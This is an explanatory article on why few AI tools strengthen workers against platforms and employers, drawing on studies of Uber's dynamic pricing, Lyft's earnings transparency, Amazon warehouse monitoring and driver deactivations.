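# AI tools that strengthen workers against employers and platforms: who builds them and why so few exist

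## What does it mean for AI to work on the worker's side?

Many employers now manage people partly through software that allocates jobs and shifts, sets pay, monitors how fast people work, rates them and sometimes dismisses them. Researchers call this algorithmic management. It goes furthest on labour platforms such as the ride-hailing company Uber, where a phone app does most of what a supervisor once did. AI and data tools on the worker's side help people check what they earn, turn down bad jobs, appeal against a dismissal or bargain together. There are far fewer of these tools, and it is an open question whether markets will supply more of them unaided.

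Uber's British drivers have an obvious use for an AI tool that works on their side. When the app offers a trip, the driver sees the pay but not the passenger's price. Uber has both numbers and bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid.

Uber drivers in Britain could once use their own pay to work out what a passenger had paid. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes how this changed, drawing on two years of research alongside drivers and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit for gig workers. Fares used to depend on distance and time, and Uber kept a fixed percentage, at first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm sets the customer's price and the worker's pay separately for each job. The take rate, the share of the customer's price that the platform keeps, now changes from trip to trip. Since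 December 2024 Uber has shown drivers a weekly average, but no figure for any single trip. At a workshop the researchers held, one driver described asking a passenger what she had paid, before Uber banned the question. She had paid £64 and the driver got £32. Another driver said of Uber that "they invest a lot in AI, but they don't invest in our tools".

Anyone who knows what the passenger paid and what the driver received can easily calculate the platform's take rate. *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (2025), by the US advocacy group National Employment Law Project (NELP), gives the example of a trip for which the passenger paid $72.75 and the driver received $24.82, so Uber's take rate was 66%. NELP chose that trip to make a point, and it doesn't show the average. Definitions of the take rate also differ. Uber excludes passenger promotions and third-party fees from its cut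 when it calculates the weekly averages for British drivers, while Binns and colleagues do not.

Platforms have no technical reason to hide the passenger's price from drivers. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) reproduced a driver's screenshots from a trip in Columbus, Ohio, which showed the customer's price, the driver's $14.55 and Uber's $13.49. Colorado has since required ride-hailing companies to tell drivers both what the customer paid and what the driver received, according to the summary in Plural Policy's *Transportation Network Company Transparency* (2024).

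### Countervailing power

*The Essential Galbraith* (2001) reprints the chapter of John Kenneth Galbraith's *American Capitalism* (1952) that named the general idea "countervailing power". Economists of the time expected competition to restrain powerful firms, because an employer who underpaid would lose his workers to one who paid better. Galbraith thought that this restraint had weakened as a few giant firms came to dominate each industry, and that another had grown up on the opposite side of the market, among the firms' customers, suppliers and workers. Steel was his clearest case. In the early 1920s American steelworkers still had a twelve-hour day and a 72-hour week, with a 24-hour stint every fortnight when the shifts changed, and most of them could not simply move elsewhere. Galbraith called countervailing power "a self-generating force" because the steel companies' power gave workers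 a reason to organise and their profits gave workers something to win. He credited the steelworkers' union less to its leaders than to the companies.

He also later admitted that he had carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme", though he had already listed exceptions in 1952. Countervailing power needs "a certain minimum opportunity and capacity for organization", which small house-builders, each buying materials alone from strong suppliers, never had. The people it protects don't have to create it themselves. American shoppers got it from the chain stores, which forced down manufacturers' prices for their own commercial reasons, while Scandinavian shoppers formed co-operatives for the same purpose. Drivers and couriers could in principle get help either from a company that sells them an app or from an organisation that they run.

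A countervailing tool is an AI or data tool that workers control and that improves their terms with an employer or platform. Control depends on who decides what the tool measures, who sees the data, and who can change it or switch it off. Better terms mean better pay, hours, security or treatment.

Control matters because whoever runs a tool decides how it measures work. Uber counts a driver's working time from accepting a job until drop-off. A British employment tribunal, in a ruling the Supreme Court upheld in 2021, also counted the time a driver spends logged in and waiting. Binns and colleagues plotted hourly pay on both definitions, and drivers at the workshop called the tribunal's version "the real line". The data came from Uber's own records, but Uber would have had little reason to plot pay that way.

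The researchers got those records through data access requests, which are legal demands by people for a copy of the data an organisation holds on them. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European data protection law, gives people the right to make these requests. A typical reply from Uber contained 40 to 45 files, with no trip number to link a passenger's fare to the driver's payment, and the researchers had to write software before the records were of much use.

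Colorado's law separates funding a worker organisation from controlling it. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-075* (2024) provides for a driver support organisation to help drivers challenge a deactivation, which is the removal of a worker's access to a platform and in effect a dismissal. The law counts any block of 72 hours or more. The ride-hailing companies must pay for the organisation, up to seven cents a trip. But the organisation must be member-led and may take no other funding from the companies, and the law treats even accepting drivers' names or contact details from the companies as excessive influence.

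### Why pro-worker AI is a different thing

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) use the similar term "pro-worker AI" for a different idea, AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. One of their examples is an assistant from the electrical company Schneider Electric. A technician uploads pictures of the hardware, and the model compares them with a database of past problems and suggests what to try next. Engineers who use it reportedly finish maintenance reports in half the time. The economists have no wage data, but they expect the tool to raise demand for electricians and therefore their wages, which would not require any change in who sets their pay.

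Conversely, a tool that showed drivers the passenger's fare and Uber's take rate might get them more money, but it would not make them better drivers or restore the value of a taxi driver's knowledge of places and routes. Acemoglu and colleagues do not count ride-hailing itself as pro-worker, because it made that knowledge unnecessary and opened the trade to almost any adult with a car and a smartphone.

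A case from China shows how much a tool can help workers without being countervailing. In *Empowering Inclusive Work*, Chen, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) studied deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers on one of the country's largest food-delivery platforms, comparing them with other couriers before and after the platform introduced an AI calling tool. Couriers often have to phone the customer to get through the gate of a housing complex. Deaf couriers could not call, so some customers gave them bad ratings, which led to fines. With the new tool, the courier picks a ready-made message or types one. A natural-sounding AI voice then phones the customer, explains that the courier has a hearing impairment, and passes on the request, such as one for a door code.

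Two of the researchers gave the main figures in an interview, Hoover Institution's *AI For Hearing-Impaired Workers* (2026). Before the tool arrived in mid-2022, deaf couriers earned 10% less an hour than others, although the platform paid everyone the same rate per order. The tool closed about a third of that pay gap and about two-thirds of the gap in bad ratings, with the largest gains among couriers who had profound hearing loss. (Acemoglu and colleagues, who cite a 2025 version of the study, write that it closed the ratings gap altogether. The later figures are the ones to use.)

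The platform also gained. It already made more profit from deaf couriers than from others because they worked longer hours and quit less often, and the tool widened both differences. Hoffman called introducing the tool "privately optimal" for the platform, and the platform's main rival soon copied it. Both of China's big delivery platforms now have similar features or programmes. China Daily (2026) reported that Meituan upgraded its features for deaf couriers in December 2024, with speech-to-text as well as AI calling. A programme at its competitor Taobao Instant Commerce has reached more than 5,000 riders, according to City News Service.

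The couriers are better off, and nobody had to pressure the platforms, but the platform owns the tool and could withdraw it. The couriers earned more by delivering faster and incurring fewer fines, under pay and penalty rules that the platform sets. A countervailing tool might have challenged the fine itself, on behalf of a deaf courier whom a customer had marked down for not telephoning.

The other pair of examples in Acemoglu and colleagues' paper is harder to classify. Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant for cleaners, which a start-up developed with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities in the US Pacific Northwest. It guides each worker through the tasks in the work orders, for instance by suggesting the right product and technique for a grease stain. It also uses computer vision to check that the work meets the contract, and sends the worker back if it does not.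 Amazon Flex is the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and deactivate delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two use similar technology, and attribute the difference between them to "intention rather than technology". In their view, Companion's designers mean to support workers' autonomy, while Flex looks like a means of central control.

Intention seems a weak safeguard here. The same camera check that reassures a cleaner also gives the employer a record of every missed stain. The economists ask whether employers will eventually find Companion more profitable as a surveillance tool, and say they cannot answer with confidence. If the cleaners, or a body that answered to them, held the records and could veto new uses, a later manager's change of mind would matter much less. Companion may well be pro-worker AI as it stands, but whether it is a countervailing tool depends on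 arrangements like these, which a description of the software does not settle.

### Five jobs for a countervailing tool

Tools of this kind can do at least five jobs for workers. Some of the examples below exist and others are only possibilities.

- Measuring pay: the Shipt Calculator, which researchers built with worker groups, pools pay data from people who work for the delivery platform Shipt, and a project called FairFare estimates Uber's take rate in the United States.
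- Choosing between offers: an app could divide each offer by its miles and compare it with the driver's usual rate, which for the Ohio driver in The Markup's story had been around $1 a mile.
- Contesting a decision: a program could turn a deactivated driver's trip records into an appeal within the 30 days that Colorado's law allows.
- Negotiating: a union could run an employer's proposed pay formula over its members' past jobs and find out who would lose by it.
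- Organising: a chatbot for the 72,000 members of SEIU Local 503, a public-service and care workers' union in Oregon, takes questions about their contract and connects them with the union.

The chatbot comes from a US non-profit, and The Workers Lab's *Now Open for Business* calls what it offers "pro-worker support". This use of "pro-worker" is looser than the economists' and often causes confusion, because the case for calling the chatbot pro-worker rests on the union's role and has little to do with the value of anyone's skills.

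These jobs shift power to different degrees. An app that picks out good offers helps the driver who has it, but the bad offers go to somebody else, and the app helps very little if refusing a job leads to less work later. Drivers at Binns and colleagues' workshop suspected that it does. After turning down two jobs, one wondered whether the system had begun to ignore drivers who refuse. A better pay formula in a union contract covers people who never used the software. Measurement falls in between, because a driver can use a pay figure alone, and a union or a regulator can use thousands of them.

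### Too few compared with what?

People who say there are too few countervailing tools often don't say what number they are comparing against. The fact that employers have more software than workers is weaker evidence of a shortage than it seems, because a platform can spread the cost of a pricing algorithm over millions of trips. It would probably own more software than its drivers even if every useful tool for drivers already existed.

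Research on pro-worker AI does not fill the gap either. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that markets underinvest in pro-worker AI, but they concede that "no authoritative estimates exist" and rely on anecdotal evidence. In the Brookings version, they write that market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment", but in the working-paper abstract they write that these failures "may lead to underinvestment". Their claim also concerns tools that raise the value of skills, so even if it is right, it does not show whether markets underinvest in pay calculators.

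A more useful standard is that there are too few tools if nobody builds one that would bring workers, taken together, more than it costs to build and run. This can at least be checked against cases, but people may disagree about what counts as a benefit. Part of what a countervailing tool gains for a driver is money the platform would otherwise have kept. A reader who cares only about the size of the economy will not count that money as a benefit, and may see no shortage where a reader who cares about how pay is divided sees a large one.

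The market can supply a tool by itself when the platform stands to profit and many workers have the same need, as with the Chinese couriers. Hoffman himself doubted that this would hold for rarer disabilities, where an employer's profit from a tool could be less than its value to society. The market is even less likely to supply a tool when the worker's gain is the platform's loss. No platform has a reason to build a tool that helps drivers bargain down the take rate, for example. On Galbraith's account, someone else should build it, because a large take rate gives drivers both a grievance and something to gain by lowering it. It is therefore puzzling that so few such tools exist.

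## What does algorithmic management do to pay and job security?

How much drivers could gain from a tool that strengthens their position depends partly on how much they have lost to algorithmic management. The most detailed evidence on pay comes from Binns and colleagues, who used data access requests to obtain records of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers between 2016 and 2024. Hourly pay fell after Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023, and Uber took a bigger cut of expensive trips. Evidence from elsewhere is more mixed. Drivers for Lyft, Uber's American rival, seem to have gained when the company guaranteed them a share of fares and showed them what passengers paid.

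### Uber drivers before and after dynamic pricing

Uber's replies to the access requests did not give a take rate for each trip, so the researchers had to reconstruct it. Each driver signed an affidavit allowing Worker Info Exchange to make the request. Each reply included one file listing trips with the passenger's fare and another listing payments to and from the driver. Without a trip number to link them, the researchers matched payments to trips by time, then divided each payment by the fare to get the driver's share. The rest was Uber's take rate. They could check the fares in the older records, which also listed Uber's commission separately, because the commission always came to the advertised 20% or 25%.

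The researchers could not calculate Uber's take rates from February 2022 to February 2023 because the fare field in the data stopped showing what passengers had paid. This happened when Uber changed how passengers paid in order to comply partly with the Supreme Court ruling. The real fares reappeared just as dynamic pricing began in London, so the researchers compare take rates under dynamic pricing with the flat 25% that applied before February 2022.

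Pay records show that drivers' average hourly pay after inflation fell 14%, from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. These figures include time spent waiting for jobs, which the employment tribunal said should count as working time. Drivers still have to cover fuel, insurance and maintenance out of this pay.

Hourly pay on Uber's definition, which leaves out waiting time, fell by only 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91, so most of the 14% fall came from longer waits between jobs. Dividing one hourly figure by the other gives a rough estimate of the share of logged-in time that drivers spent waiting, which rose from about 40% before dynamic pricing to about 47% after it. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting for the next job than driving passengers.

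Dynamic pricing may not have caused those waits. Drivers at the researchers' workshop blamed a recruitment campaign, and one said 10,000 new drivers had joined. Extra drivers would push down hourly pay under any pricing formula. Uber doesn't pay for waiting time, so extra drivers cost it very little, and they get passengers a car sooner.

### How an unchanged average can hide a bigger cut

Before dynamic pricing, Uber kept 25% of every fare. Afterwards, its mean share was still 25%, but its median share rose to 29%. The mean was lower because Uber took very little on a minority of trips, and on some of those it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

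A mean of percentages also gives every trip the same weight, so a small percentage cut on a £5 fare offsets a large one on a £40 fare. The table shows this with five invented trips whose fares total £100.

| Passenger's fare | Uber's cut at a flat 25% | Take rate under dynamic pricing | Uber's cut under dynamic pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | £1.25 | 0% | £0.00 |
| £10 | £2.50 | 20% | £2.00 |
| £20 | £5.00 | 29% | £5.80 |
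| £25 | £6.25 | 36% | £9.00 |
| £40 | £10.00 | 40% | £16.00 |
| Total: £100 | £25.00 | Mean 25%, median 29% | £32.80 |

The mean take rate has not moved, but the driver gets £67.20 instead of £75.

The real trips followed the same pattern. The more the passenger paid, the larger Uber's percentage was and the less the driver earned per minute. Uber took more than half of some fares. Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on trips rose by 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. Uber pays its other costs out of this amount, so it isn't profit. The researchers don't say whether they adjusted these amounts for inflation. If they didn't, rising prices explain part of the increase.

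The data covered 114 drivers continuously through the year before and the year after dynamic pricing began. Under dynamic pricing, 93 of them earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts beforehand and did not clearly differ in experience or hours worked, though the drivers who gained tended to accept slightly more of the jobs Uber offered them. Average hourly pay for the 114 fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper calls this a larger drop than in the whole sample, but it is a fall of 8%, compared with 14% for the whole sample. The paper could still be right if the pay figures for the 114 are not adjusted for inflation, which it does not make clear.

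Drivers had also complained that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained statistical models to predict pay from more than 60 facts about each trip, such as its distance and the time of day. They trained each model on one year's trips and tested it on a later year's. A score of 1 is perfect, and anything below 0 is worse than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. One trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 trips, so drivers could probably learn the new pattern in time.

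The break is less clear-cut than those scores suggest. A model trained on trips from 2017, long before dynamic pricing, predicted 2023 pay fairly well, with a score of 0.79. Uber's records changed in 2022, so the −54 may partly reflect a problem with the data.

Binns and colleagues say that dynamic pricing directly explains the new spread of take rates, but they do not say the same of changes in pay, waiting or predictability, because passenger demand, traffic, the number of drivers and drivers' own habits were also changing. Their sample is small, at 258 of roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and all of them had volunteered through an organisation that campaigns against Uber's pay practices. The researchers used only replies that arrived from October 2023 onwards. By then, drivers who had lost money under dynamic pricing may have been especially keen to ask for their data, which would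 make the fall in pay look worse than it was.

In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber said that some of the claims were "totally false" and that it did not recognise the figures. It said that drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it, and that its average weekly percentage had been stable for several years. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study that finds drivers see drop* (2025) reports Uber's statement that its UK drivers took home more than £1 billion in the first quarter of 2025, up on the year before. But total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if there are more drivers or they work longer. Uber's overall cut can also grow while its average percentage stays stable, depending on how it calculates the average. Dividing all the money Uber kept by all the fares passengers paid would show its overall cut.

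### Gains for drivers at Lyft

In February 2024 Lyft promised drivers at least 70% of what their passengers paid each week, after government charges and other outside fees. Lyft would make up any shortfall. It also began showing drivers what the passenger had paid for each trip and how much Lyft had kept. The policy began in major markets and went nationwide three months later. Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026), in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, used that delay and data on about 47 million rides to compare drivers in the Los Angeles market with drivers in two neighbouring markets.

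The comparison is difficult because a driver from a neighboring market came under the new policy as soon as they dropped off a passenger in the Los Angeles market, and the most eager drivers were the most likely to do so. Li and colleagues therefore ran the analysis in four ways. One compared drivers who worked just inside the boundary with others just outside it, and another compared drivers with themselves a year earlier. In all four, weekly hours rose by between 8.6% and 33.3%, hourly earnings by at least 18%, and Lyft's revenue per driver-hour by at least 10%.

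The result for hours is more convincing than the one for hourly earnings. Li and colleagues could not see when drivers were waiting for a request, so they count working time, as Uber does, from when the driver accepts a trip. They also count weeks without work as zero, so average "hourly earnings" go up if people simply drive in more weeks. Preliminary results also suggest that some of the extra hours were not extra work, because some drivers moved time to Lyft from competing apps.

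Li and colleagues see signs that the information affected drivers in its own right, perhaps more than the guarantee did. About 7,200 of the drivers had already received more than 70% in every week before the change, so the guarantee gave them reassurance but no obvious raise. Their hours still rose by 31%, compared with 42% for the rest. The information may also have helped drivers choose their work. The share of their trips that fell in peak hours rose by 7% and the share from busy areas by 17%, and they cancelled slightly more of the trips they had accepted.

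Lyft supplied the data but did not pay for the research. No law required Lyft to make the change, and Li and colleagues think that voluntary floors like this one could replace minimum-pay rules, but six months of data from around one city is weak evidence for that. The study does show that a platform can profit from giving drivers a better deal, so it should be weighed seriously against the British evidence. But Lyft's drivers gained because the company limited how far their pay could diverge from the fare, while Uber's British drivers were losing the fixed link between the two.

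Other recent research points to gains from easier access to work and from clear rules. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig work in India, says algorithmic management has "democratised access to work". Workers interviewed for the study also suspected that apps send them fewer orders as they near a bonus, and that newcomers get more orders and better pay than experienced workers, but interviews can't confirm this. *When Algorithms Manage Humans* (2025) examines whether good personnel practices make gig workers feel that a platform is committed to them, and whether they then feel and perform better. The benefit to wellbeing was much the same however tightly the software controlled people. The benefit to performance was weakest where workers faced some control but found the system hard to interpret, and stronger where the rules were clear and mistakes could be corrected.

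### Offices and warehouses

Employers outside the gig economy use this kind of software too. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firms had at least one tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and in Japan it was 40%.

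These numbers are high partly because the definition is very broad. It covers 15 kinds of tool, with or without AI, and a program that draws up shifts or records working hours is enough to count. The number of tools per firm is more informative. According to the OECD, 76% of American managers reported ten or more of the 15, while European firms most often had three to five. Across all six countries, software that punishes poor performance was less common (14%) than software that rewards good performance (23%).

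In the OECD's survey, 60% of managers said that the tools improved their decisions. The OECD suggests that workers may benefit too, if decisions become more consistent. American managers commonly thought that the software reduced bias, whereas European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or an increase. Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools had at least one concern about them. The most common were that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (28%), that they couldn't follow the software's logic (27%) and that it did not adequately protect workers' health (27%). The OECD did not survey workers, and its results don't show what happened to their pay.

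Amazon's warehouses are the best-studied case of close monitoring by an ordinary employer. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) is based on two years of research, which included following workers' online forums and interviewing 16 workers. Workers scan their badges and almost everything they touch, and the system uses the scans to calculate an hourly work rate. According to forum posts, the standard for new pickers, who fetch items from the shelves, is more than 200 items an hour, and 420 in peak season. Workers who miss the standard can be disciplined or fired.

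A gap of more than three to five minutes between scans can be recorded as "time off task", which the worker then has to explain to a manager. One interviewee said that more than two hours of it meant instant dismissal. But the record is often wrong, because scanners log people out, conveyor belts stop, and some jobs, such as restocking a packing station, involve no scanning. Managers can correct the record, so a good relationship with them matters a great deal. One woman said she was lucky to have a good relationship with her manager after the system logged her work as an hour's break. Sixteen interviews can't establish how often this happens across a company with hundreds of thousands of warehouse workers, but they show that workers can have to answer for the software's errors.

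The evidence on injuries is more extensive, though it is hard to separate the effect of monitoring from that of the work itself. Gutelius and Pinto surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers in 2023 for *Pain Points*, and 41% reported an injury. Fortune (2023) reported that Washington State regulators directly blamed Amazon's monitoring and discipline for muscle and joint disorders, while the company said that safety was a top priority. In December 2024 the US Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, concluded that Amazon's leaders had changed the goal of an internal project from reducing injuries to raising productivity without increasing injuries.

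Automation can also make warehouses safer. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran compared more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Severe injuries were about 40% less common in warehouses with robots, but minor injuries were more common, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. But they studied robots that carry shelves and heavy loads, and didn't isolate the effect of the software that sets a worker's pace.

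Some monitoring protects workers directly. Equitable Growth (2024), a US research organisation, cites location trackers with panic buttons for hotel cleaners and cameras that warn people of danger around heavy machinery. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the research for Congress in *Digital Surveillance* (2025) and found that monitoring can make workers feel safer or cause stress and anxiety. The outcome can depend on how open employers are about the information they collect. The GAO also warns that flawed productivity benchmarks can lead to lower pay or dismissal.

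### Losing access to the app

A platform can end a driver's income immediately by deactivating the account. Walk-Morris interviewed Gregory Hardin for *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (2026). Hardin, a driver with high ratings, said that Uber cut him off after he logged in from a new iPhone. Chicago's records show that platforms reinstated fewer than 4% of the more than 30,000 drivers they removed there. A longer reprint, POWER Orlando's *Rideshare drivers want a fair hearing before losing their jobs* (2026), gives the figure as about 3.5% for January 2019 to July 2026. The rate has not improved since NBC Chicago's *‘Heartbreaking': Rideshare drivers say they were suddenly deactivated, left jobless* reported 3.7% among 20,659 drivers between 2019 and 2024.

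Deactivation is especially severe in Chicago because once one company deactivates a driver, the city suspends their ride-hailing licence, which shuts them out of every other app. Ceresa Cohran, a single mother of four with a 4.92-star rating, needed three weeks to learn from Uber that a passenger had accused her of spitting, which she denies. Lyft then deactivated her too and wrote that it had no information about the incident. Her car was repossessed. She sued both companies and the city, and can drive for Uber again after a settlement. Another 4,131 drivers lost access over a "public safety concern", which is the third most common reason on record and which the city's rules do not define.

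The low reinstatement rate doesn't show how many of these decisions were wrong, because it is a share of everyone the platforms removed, including people who never appealed and people who really had assaulted a passenger. Platforms do make mistakes. ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026) describes several drivers who got their accounts back after they went to the television station. ABC7 Chicago's *Uber deactivation blunder* reports that Uber mistook a woman's provisional licence for a forgery and kept her off the app for three months, then apologised and gave her money for the earnings she had missed.

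Uber insisted that a human, not AI, had made that mistake, and it says people review every appeal. The Chicago figures therefore measure how hard it is to get back onto a platform, but not how often an algorithm was at fault. The difference may not matter much to the driver if the human reviewer doesn't explain the decision either.

New York's figures on driver deactivation conflict because they cover different drivers. *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) describes a civil rights group's analysis of a survey of nearly 350 deactivated drivers. More than 90% remained locked out, although nearly all had appealed, and at least 70% had received no warning. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which is campaigning for a law against unfair deactivation, collected the survey, and drivers who got back to work within a week had little reason to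 fill it in. The Independent Drivers Guild, a workers' organisation that Uber partly funds, replied that it had won reinstatement in 90% of the cases it opened, for more than 4,000 drivers in a year, but it counted only drivers who had come to it. If the guild's figure is even roughly right, drivers with an organisation's support do far better than Chicago's drivers have done.

Deactivation is also rare in any one year. Uber said that it permanently removed fewer than 2% of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025, mostly for fraud or safety reasons. According to Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers*, that could still be about 1,500 people. Passengers have an interest in how appeals work too, and Lyft argues that people who complain about a driver should not be forced to testify at a hearing.

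### Lost information

British drivers lost information under dynamic pricing, though how much pay they lost is uncertain. When Uber took a flat 25% commission, a driver who received £15 knew that the passenger had paid £20. Under dynamic pricing, £15 could come from a fare of £14 or £30, and Uber removed the fare from drivers' weekly earnings reports at the same time. Drivers can't use Uber's weekly averages to identify which trips were a bad deal. This lack of information affects the 21 drivers whose hourly pay went up as much as the 93 whose pay went down.

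Comparing offers with other drivers also helps less than it used to. Binns and colleagues quote Uber's chief executive telling investors in 2024 that the company was focused on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. If two drivers get different offers, they cannot easily tell whether the trips differ or Uber is treating them differently.

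Workers elsewhere lack different information or evidence. Amazon's pickers can see their own speed all day on screens at their workstations, but some had to find out from colleagues or the internet how the system tracked them. When the system makes a mistake, they have only their own account of what happened. Cohran had enough data about her driving, but for three weeks she could not answer a passenger's accusation because she didn't know what the passenger had said.

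More information would have let British drivers see Uber taking a bigger cut of expensive trips as it happened, but it would not have shortened the waits that caused most of the fall in their pay. Before dynamic pricing, a driver could check Uber's cut in a few seconds without help. Once dynamic pricing began, measuring the cut took Binns and colleagues two years and required records from 258 drivers, which a non-profit helped request.

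## Why might markets supply too few tools for workers?

About 100,000 people drive for Uber in Britain, and most would presumably like to know how much the company keeps from each trip. A need that common usually attracts a business, but each driver would gain only a little from a tool that met it, and many could benefit without paying. Uber also has more money than its drivers, holds the data and controls their access to work. Developers can usually earn more by selling to employers.

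It is less obvious that society as a whole loses when nobody builds such a tool.

### A $10 million tool that earns $40,000

Suppose a tool costs $2 million a year to run and raises the pay of 100,000 drivers by $100 each. The drivers gain $10 million in total, five times what the tool costs. But if only 2% of them pay for it, at $20 a year, it brings in $40,000, which covers about a week of its running costs.

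| Invented example | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Cost of running the tool | 2,000,000 |
| Gain to 100,000 drivers at $100 each | 10,000,000 |
| Revenue if 2% of drivers pay $20 | 40,000 |
| Revenue if every driver pays $20 | 2,000,000 |
| Most the platform would pay to keep the drivers' gain for itself | 10,000,000 |

One problem is that a gain of $100 a year is only about $2 a week. A driver could reasonably decide that this isn't worth the trouble of finding the tool, checking that it is honest and connecting it to a work account. The developer has to persuade thousands of drivers one at a time, and if advertising costs $20 for each new subscriber, it uses up all of the first year's revenue. Still, many phone apps survive on small payments, and this one would break even if 40,000 drivers paid $50 each.

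Free-riding, or benefiting from something without helping to pay for it, makes 40,000 subscribers unlikely. If the tool finds each subscriber better trips, the developer can lock out anyone who hasn't paid. But if it exposes a bad pay formula and the platform then improves the formula, a driver who never subscribed gets the same $100 as one who did. The economist Mancur Olson described this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a large group, one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference to the result, so even people who badly want the result have a reason to let others contribute. Olson thought that large groups overcame this mainly by making members pay or by offering them benefits that non-members could not have. Colorado's levy on ride-hailing trips is also compulsory, but the companies pay it.

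Information about pay is especially hard to sell. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that competitive markets push the price of information towards zero, so weaker parties can't profit from producing it. Once one driver posts the platform's average cut in a group chat, the others in the chat don't need to buy the figure. Developers therefore earn more from tools that pick out good offers for individual subscribers.

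The platform has no such difficulty, because it makes a single decision and can't leave the bill to anyone else. If the drivers' $10 million comes out of its revenue, it would pay up to $10 million a year to keep the money, which is 250 times what the drivers pay for the tool. It could spend the money on lawyers, on changing its app so that the tool stops working, or on hiring the tool's developer. However, it only has a reason to do so if the drivers gain at its expense. A tool that saved each driver $100 on fuel would not cost the platform anything.

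A rival platform that pays better might also pay for the comparison itself, because some drivers will switch to the rival if they find out. Galbraith's chain stores came to help shoppers in the same way.

Developers also need data, and the platform holds most of it. A business that reconstructed take rates as Binns and colleagues did would have to pay for that work before it had anything to sell. A tool that compares drivers' pay is also of little use to the first few people who join, because they have few others to compare themselves with. Without this data, workers have to argue from anecdotes. Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026) describes a drivers' union that asked the city council for a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to help displaced drivers. The union said drivers had reported lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since the driverless-taxi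 company Waymo arrived in June 2025, which Uber and Lyft could easily check against their own records.

Fear of retaliation can put workers off even a free tool. Suppose a driver earns $30,000 a year from a platform and thinks using the tool carries a 1-in-300 chance of losing a year's income. The expected loss is $100, enough to cancel a $100 gain from using it. The driver may be wrong about the risk, but platforms explain so few of their decisions that retaliation is hard to rule out. Workers who avoid a tool out of fear are also hard to count. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,500 American workers about AI, warns that some may have held back honest answers even from academic researchers because they worried about their jobs or about surveillance.

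A developer who can predict what a trip should pay could sell that skill to drivers for $40,000 or to a platform for much more. Acemoglu and colleagues describe how this kind of choice becomes habitual. The leading AI companies have built their expertise and sales around automation software for businesses, and start-ups have reason to make the same sort of product because they often build on those companies' systems and hope to sell to them. The economists also discussed how established companies often buy promising start-ups, according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026). *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) adds that publication norms, leaderboards and benchmark design influence AI research, and that economic models seldom include them.

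### Market failure or transfer?

In the invented example, the drivers' $10 million comes from the platform. If nothing else changes, society has spent $2 million to move $10 million from one group to another. Economists call it a market failure when people miss out on something worth more than it costs, so the absence of this tool would count as one only if the tool also created more than $2 million in new value.

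It might do so where the employer has monopsony power, which is the power to pay less than a worker's output is worth because workers cannot easily leave. Economists measure how readily workers leave with an elasticity, here called e. If e is 4, a 1% pay cut costs the employer about 4% of its labour. The most profitable wage for the employer is then:

wage = value of output × e / (1 + e)

The economist Wilbur Townsend derives this from a simple model of one firm. The firm's profit is (p − w) × L, where p is the value of an hour's output, w is the hourly wage, and L is the number of hours people will work at that wage. A slightly higher wage costs the firm more for every hour it already buys but attracts extra hours, each of which earns the firm p − w. Profit is highest where these two effects balance, and rearranging that condition gives the formula.

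Suppose an hour's work produces $25. When e is 4, the employer pays 80% of that, or $20. Cutting pay by another 1% would save 20 cents an hour, or about $20 over 100 hours. But the employer would also lose four of those hours, and with them $5 of profit each, or $20, so it gains nothing by paying less. When e is 9, the employer pays 90%, or $22.50.

A tool can raise e if workers stay put because they don't know what else is available. *Monopsony in Labor Markets* (Sokolova and Sorensen, 2020) lists this lack of information as one source of monopsony and points out that people may also prefer an employer for reasons other than pay. A pay comparison won't do much to move workers who stay for a short commute or a friendly manager.

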